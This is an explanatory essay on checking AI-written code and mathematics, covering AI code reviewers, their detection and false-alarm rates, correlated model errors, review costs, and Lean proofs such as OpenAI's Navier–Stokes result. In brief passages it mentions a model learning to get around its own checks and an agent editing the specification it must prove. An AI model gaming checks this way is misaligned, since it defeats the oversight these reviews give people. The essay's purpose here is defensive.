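An AI reviewer needs access to the whole codebase because a change to one file can break another. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI reviewer that OpenAI trained for its engineers. In the paper's tests, a model that could open the repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one given only the changed lines.

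The agent that wrote the retry function assumed that a late reply meant no money had moved. If an AI reviewer reads that agent's explanation before checking the code, it may accept the same assumption, much as an expected result can bias agents that rerun code.

Evidence lets a person confirm a finding quickly. In Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, an engineer requires each finding to give the location, what is wrong, why it matters, the evidence, a suggested fix and the reviewer's confidence. One of the engineer's AI reviewers flagged code that left out fields required by JSON-RPC, a standard for messages between programs, and cited the relevant section so the engineer could quickly check the claim. For the shop, the best evidence would be a test that shows the double charge. A comment that "the retry logic may be unsafe" would leave the person to do most of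 the checking.

Each reviewer usually has one job, such as security or test quality. In Anthropic's product, a final agent removes duplicates and ranks the findings, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises*. The reviewers don't need to vote, because it is enough for one of them to prove a bug. If they keep reporting the same kind of fault, the team can write an automatic check for it.

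Evidence can show that code breaks a documented rule, but a person still has to decide whether the rule should apply. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says the tool's findings neither approve nor block a pull request.

### A second model or a second look

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether the reviewer should be a different model from the author. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, split equally among Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten conditions. A program matched their findings to the planted errors.

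| Two separate reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Both by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The last row leaves out one piece of work because a review failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the same 145 errors, and a gap that small could be due to chance. So the mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model from Claude.

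The 56.7% may also be too high. It comes from the first run of each review, and other combinations of runs gave between 44.7% and 56.7%. The matching program could credit a finding just for naming the right line. It also looked for Korean keywords, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English. It may therefore have given Claude too little credit and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

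Starting a new session made little measurable difference. Claude's F1 score, which combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, a gap that could be chance. A repeated review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session. A new session is still a sensible precaution because it takes almost no effort.

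A different model isn't useful as a checker if it is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it had the same information as the author, lower than Claude's score when reviewing its own work.

### Detection and false flags in code, results and data

Independent researcher Zhaohe Dong measured how well an AI auditor did on several kinds of work in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). For code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, audited them. The auditor read each item four or eight times, and an item counted as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

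| Work | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reported results that were consistently wrong | 92% (23 of 25) | 16% (12 of 74) |
| Data tables | 46.4% | 2.9% |

The general code consisted of short Python functions. The faulty functions had passed the tests that their author could see but failed hidden ones, so the easiest faults were already gone. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings flagged 30.0%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points. Twenty readings by three models flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions, but also 36.0% of the correct ones.

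Telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised detection by 30.9 points, but it also raised false flags by 20.7 points. In a related test, the AI that wrote the code revised it once after the audit. The extra instruction raised the share of programs that then passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

A stronger model from the same company as the code's author flagged four of the 110 faulty functions, compared with the usual auditor's 33. It was also less likely to rate a fault as serious. When Dong counted milder findings too, it flagged 59.1% and the usual auditor 34.5%, but both also flagged more sound code. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-flag rate. In one apparent exception, with four readings each, GPT-6 Astra found 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than the usual auditor,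 with no clear difference in false flags, but this comparison was exploratory.

The first three models never flagged 57 of the faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these cases the specification didn't say what the function should do. No human checked the ratings, but they suggest that catching some defects takes a better specification rather than a better reviewer.

For scientific code, the auditor sometimes objected that one step of a program didn't solve the whole problem. Telling the auditor that the step was the task cut false flags from 68.7% to 36.0%, but detection also appeared to fall. Some of the remaining flags counted as false may be correct, because other researchers have found contradictory instructions and faulty tests in this benchmark.

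The reported results came with a program, a log, a results file and a written report. In 49 faulty cases these did not match, and an ordinary program that traces each number to its source flagged all 49. In the other 25 faulty cases, the same wrong number appeared everywhere, so the tracing program found nothing. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report listed 1,000. Eight of its 12 flags on sound results pointed to real mistakes in how the study had built the items.

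For data, an ordinary program based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The AI auditor flagged 65 of the faulty tables, and together they flagged 112. For example, the auditor detected that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, a fault that also affected the Duke test set. An ordinary program can find duplicates quickly, so it makes sense to run one first and use the AI for faults that require some interpretation.

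These items were small, and most of the science faults were artificial. The study also includes a real failure of AI review. An AI agent designed and ran the experiments under Dong's direction, and another company's model reviewed each report between three and 21 times. In one experiment the auditor read the wrong program 384 times, and neither the automatic checks nor the AI reviewer noticed. The agent found the mistake while reading a rating sheet. The paper calls such reviews "a filter of unknown recall", meaning nobody knows what share of the errors they catch.

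Results vary just as much in other studies. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) turned 584 known defects from real software projects into review tasks, and even the best systems found only about a third. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), different reviewing models caught 31 to 46 of 47 planted defects and rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. The pipeline's developers chose the model that caught the most defects. It also rejected the most sound changes, though most of those rejections named real weaknesses in the tests or code.

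### Whether models miss the same errors

A second model adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Of the 150 errors in Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 had 35 finds in common, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found 65. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with the roughly 64% expected if their successes had been unrelated. The two models differ enough to be useful together, but some errors are hard for both.

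*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), they calculate:

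Effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made up of five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right on about 92% of one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

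Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. These judges were choosing the better of two AI answers, so the figures may not apply to finding bugs.

There is some evidence of shared blind spots in code too. *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to search 20 projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The agents agreed with each other but not with the maintainers. Some of their extra findings may be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, but agreement between agents doesn't mean they have found the bugs maintainers would.

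This casts doubt on Clinton's claim, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions may lead the agents to look at different things, but agents that run on the same model could still share many errors, and the article gives no measurements of the overlap.

Most AI review of agent-written code on GitHub also stays within one product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, though it may have used different models for the two jobs.

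### What AI companies report from their own code

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI reviewers on nearly all their own code changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to InfoQ (2026), the system found an average of 7.5 issues per pull request when more than 1,000 lines changed and 0.5 when fewer than 50 did. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the actual error rate may be higher because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

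At OpenAI, engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

Neither set of figures shows how many bugs the reviewers missed, but past incidents give some idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar test at the software company Datadog, which ran Codex on old pull requests that had contributed to incidents. Engineers said its comments would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents examined.

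People had reviewed the Datadog changes and missed the faults, so these are real gains. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which probably made relevant comments easier to recognise. Neither company says how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes in the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell these reviewers.

### What the flags cost

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI reviewer reads 1,000 items, of which 5% are defective. It catches 57% of the defective items and also flags 10% of the sound ones:

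- Of the 50 defective items, it flags 28 or 29.
- Of the 950 sound items, it flags 95.
- That makes about 124 flags, of which 23% are real.
- At 15 minutes per flag, people spend about 31 hours checking them.
- The reviewer misses 21 or 22 defective items.

Checking all 1,000 items at 15 minutes each would take a person 250 hours, so the AI reviewer saves a lot of time. But about 2.5% of the items it passes are still defective, compared with 5% before the review. That may be good enough for routine changes but not for changes to payment code.

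The result depends heavily on how common defects are. If 1% of the items are defective, only about one in 18 of the 105 flags is real. People who find 17 false alarms for every real one may stop reading carefully. At the earlier defect rate of 5%, halving the false-flag rate would save about 12 hours without causing more defects to be missed.

Trębacz and colleagues value a finding in a similar way, multiplying the chance that it is correct by what it would save, then subtracting the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm. In the example, if false alarms waste only the time spent on them, checking a finding is worthwhile when catching a defect saves more than about 65 minutes.

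Anthropic's reviewer also costs $15 to $25 to run per pull request, according to Dominguez (2026), *Anthropic Just Shipped the Code Reviewer That Catches What Humans Miss*. For 1,000 pull requests, that is $15,000 to $25,000, or roughly $530 to $880 for each defect caught in the example. A simpler reviewer would cost less but might find fewer defects.

Messy code costs more to review. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had three models review and fix 465 agent-written pull requests, then compared the tokens used with the code's CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, so a typical healthy file (9.7) would take about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than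 a typical unhealthy one (2.8).

The agents took more steps to review unhealthy code but didn't write more comments about it. The association between unhealthy code and extra steps disappeared after an adjustment for file size, so large files may be the main reason for the extra steps. Asking the agent for smaller files could help, although the study is observational. One author works for CodeScene, which produces the code health score.

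### When to rely on an AI reviewer

The main argument for AI review is that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, or people lose reliable control. A team can run ten times as many AI reviews by paying for more computing, but it can't quickly hire and train ten times as many engineers. Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI reviewer caught many known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code.

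Critics can object that, with an AI reviewer, someone who doesn't know whether to trust the agent's code still has to decide whether to trust another model's opinion of it. OpenAI's code writer and reviewer use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks, but they have no direct way to measure this. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

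AI review and automatic tests can both keep up with a growing amount of code, but AI review can also catch faults that nobody thought to test for. The team must then judge whether to trust the reviewer, which is easier than judging whether to trust each change. It can't know in advance which of 1,000 changes are bad, but it can plant errors in code and see how many the AI reviewer finds, just as it could with a human reviewer.

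Those tests should also include correct items, to measure false alarms, and the team should repeat them whenever the model or its instructions change. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds 29 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 71%. Preparing the test needn't take long. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert took about five minutes to check each pair of clean and faulty programs, so 50 pairs would take about four hours. Those programs were short, and larger ones would take longer.

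Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the team should also track bugs that reach users. For each one, it can record whether the AI reviewer checked the change, whether it flagged a problem, and whether a person dismissed that flag. If the reviewer checked the change but didn't flag the bug, the team may need a better reviewer or a clearer specification. If people dismissed a correct warning, reducing false flags would probably help more.

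Users don't notice every bug, so a person should also read a random sample of the items the AI passed. According to Clinton, Anthropic samples its automated approvals this way. It also has people approve a new AI reviewer's comments until they trust the reviewer, and its security team tries to get malicious changes past it. The article doesn't say how many got through.

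## Replacing part of the check with a machine-checked proof

An AI reviewer that finds nothing wrong with a change may have missed a fault. For some code, and for most mathematics, the author can instead supply a proof that a simple program checks step by step. If the program accepts the proof, the reader doesn't have to follow it, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The reader still has to work out what the proof establishes.

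### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. The user writes definitions, a statement and its proof. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Authors often use commands that search for proof steps. A faulty command can't get a false step accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the command produces. The kernel is short enough that other programmers have written their own versions, so a sceptical reader can check a proof with several of them.

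Here is a function for the online shop, with a proof about it:

```lean
def finalPrice (price discount : Nat) : Nat :=
  price - discount

theorem never_above_price (price discount : Nat) :
    finalPrice price discount ≤ price :=
  Nat.sub_le price discount
```

The last line is the proof, and the reader can ignore it. In a real project, it might be thousands of lines long. A person still has to read the rest:

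- The definitions. `Nat` is a whole number from zero upwards, here an amount in pence. Subtraction of such numbers stops at zero in Lean, so a £50 voucher on a £30 order gives a price of £0. The shop may or may not want that.
- The statement. It promises only that the customer never pays more than the price. A function that charged everyone nothing would also satisfy it.
- The assumptions. Suppose the theorem applied only when `discount < 0`. No `Nat` is below zero, so the theorem would be true of any function, even one that doubled the price.

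Assumptions can also come from outside the theorem. Lean has a marker, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and an author can declare any claim an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Searching for `sorry` would not reveal an added axiom. Quartz reported that the Lean files for ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step was verified, but the absence of `sorry` alone does not rule out added axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and also shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`.

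### A specification that accepts wrong code

Suppose the shop wants a function that sorts a list of prices, and the specification requires only that the output be in order, with no item larger than the next. This function meets it:

```lean
def sort (prices : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

It returns an empty list for any input. An empty list has no items out of order, so an agent can prove that the function always returns an ordered list, and Lean will accept the proof. The first repairs that come to mind still allow wrong answers. For the input 3, 1, 1:

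| Requirement for the output | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same values (ignoring repeats) | 1, 3, 3 |
| In order, and with each value as many times as in the input | None |

The last version allows only 1, 1, 3. That is enough for plain numbers, but if the function sorts orders by price, two orders with the same price could appear in either sequence. A shop that wants the earlier order first has to add that requirement to the specification.

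The specification also sets no limit on running time. A function that tried every arrangement until it found an ordered one would meet the specification. But 20 prices have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

A reviewer can look for gaps like these by asking a second agent to write the most useless program that still meets the specification. The reviewer should also keep the specification in a file the first agent can't edit, so that the agent can't make the task easier by changing what it has to prove.

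### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example for software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, unrelated to Lean's, is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

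Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those, 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Even counting only those 11, the proof took five times as much work as the code. The specification was about 4,900 lines, which is still a lot for a person to read. The team also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

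In mathematics, the best-known case is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

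In 2003, Thomas Hales started a project to write his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture in a form that software could check. He and his colleagues finished it 11 years later, in August 2014, and the paper about the project has 22 authors. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Readers who trust the proof checkers no longer have to rely on the referees, who were 99% certain that the proof was correct.

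### What AI has changed

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published the largest test so far of AI-written verified code. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code along with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a proof tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds more of the proof automatically, though the tasks also differed between languages.

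Models were less reliable at writing the specification. In another 2025 test, by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model got the specification right, neither too loose nor too strict, on only about half of 189 tasks. Current models would probably do much better on both tests.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have translated 26 textbooks into formal code, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents had written in 11 days. By November, its researchers said the same job took 30 hours. The September version had about 13 million lines, which nobody is likely to read, but the theorem's statement is only one line long: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

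Formalising old results can also reveal mistakes in them. The startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

The cost per result varies widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the ten results from August, each on a long-standing open problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the stated computing cost as about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result. OpenAI's most famous proof, described below, cost millions of dollars.

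These successes may not carry over to everyday software. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, but somebody has to write a formal specification for a billing program. Proofs are probably most useful for code that many people rely on and that has a short specification, such as sorting or encryption.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

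Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" and lists the computer-science results, marking which have Lean proofs.

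For the rest, a specialist has to follow the argument line by line, which is slow even for short proofs. When AI systems answered research questions in an earlier challenge called First Proof, Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the answers, and that they soon questioned some that had looked credible.

If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. If a specialist needed three days to check each one, checking them all would take one person 648 working days, or nearly three years. Producing them took about 648 hours of computing.

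Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae reports that outside experts found them. A proof checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Reviewers without one could start with the results that other results depend on.

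Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof.

By late November, no outside reviewer had fully reviewed the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but expected errors, possibly serious ones, in those without Lean proofs. Reviewers also had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

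A formal proof can give readers good reason to believe a result without helping them understand why it is true. One release of new proofs included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and a Lean proof to go with it. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by anyone yet. He quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the Unique Games paper reads like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

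### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

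The Lean version took 17 hours, far less than a person would have needed. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, cites an older figure of 40 hours to formalise one textbook page and estimates that the cost has fallen about 10,000-fold. At 40 hours a page, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours, about 390 times as long as the Lean version took. A research paper is harder to formalise than a textbook, so the true ratio may be higher. Neither figure for hours includes the cost of computing.

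*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes what an outsider should do before relying on the Lean files:

1. Compile them in a clean environment.
2. Check which other files and axioms they use.
3. Confirm that the formal statements match the ones the Clay institute published.

Nobody outside OpenAI had announced doing all this by 20 September. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR that month for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) still believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned little from the paper because it was so hard to read.

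In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof use different arguments. One lemma in the written proof states a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the bound and its proof differ.

In their simplest example, they gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

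Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result therefore looks sound if the Lean statement expresses the problem correctly, but the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's arguments.

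They also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in translating mathematical text into Lean. People can still compare one paper with its Lean version, but the comparison is slow. Software reviewers can have the same problem when an agent submits verified code with a written explanation, because the proof covers only the code.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay institute wouldn't consider the solution yet anyway, because it first requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to The Dreamers.

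Checking the statement can require experts. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of part of another prize problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe subatomic particles. The formal version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the formal version matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. With the Lean proof they didn't need to, but they still had to know enough physics to recognise the right definitions.

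### What a proof can't establish

A proof can show that a program calculates an average correctly, but not that the data are accurate. In the shop's analysis of discount codes, an agent could prove that its script subtracts every refund listed in the file. It couldn't prove that no refunds are missing from the file, or that the discounts caused customers to spend more. Even with a verified program, the Duke researchers could have given patients the wrong drugs, because the labels in their data were swapped.

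The same limit applies wherever code depends on something outside it. For example, a proof about the shop's payment function can't show how the payment company handles a repeated request.

A proof also doesn't show that anyone needed the answer. Mathematicians consider the Navier–Stokes question important, but the result has no immediate practical use because real fluids consist of molecules. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting. Seven of Buzzard's 30 manuscripts were relevant, which suggests how much sorting is left for specialists.

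Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The list would help people estimate how often the model succeeds and how much to trust its results when they come without a proof. Failed attempts don't make a valid proof any less valid, though they can weaken a statistical finding.
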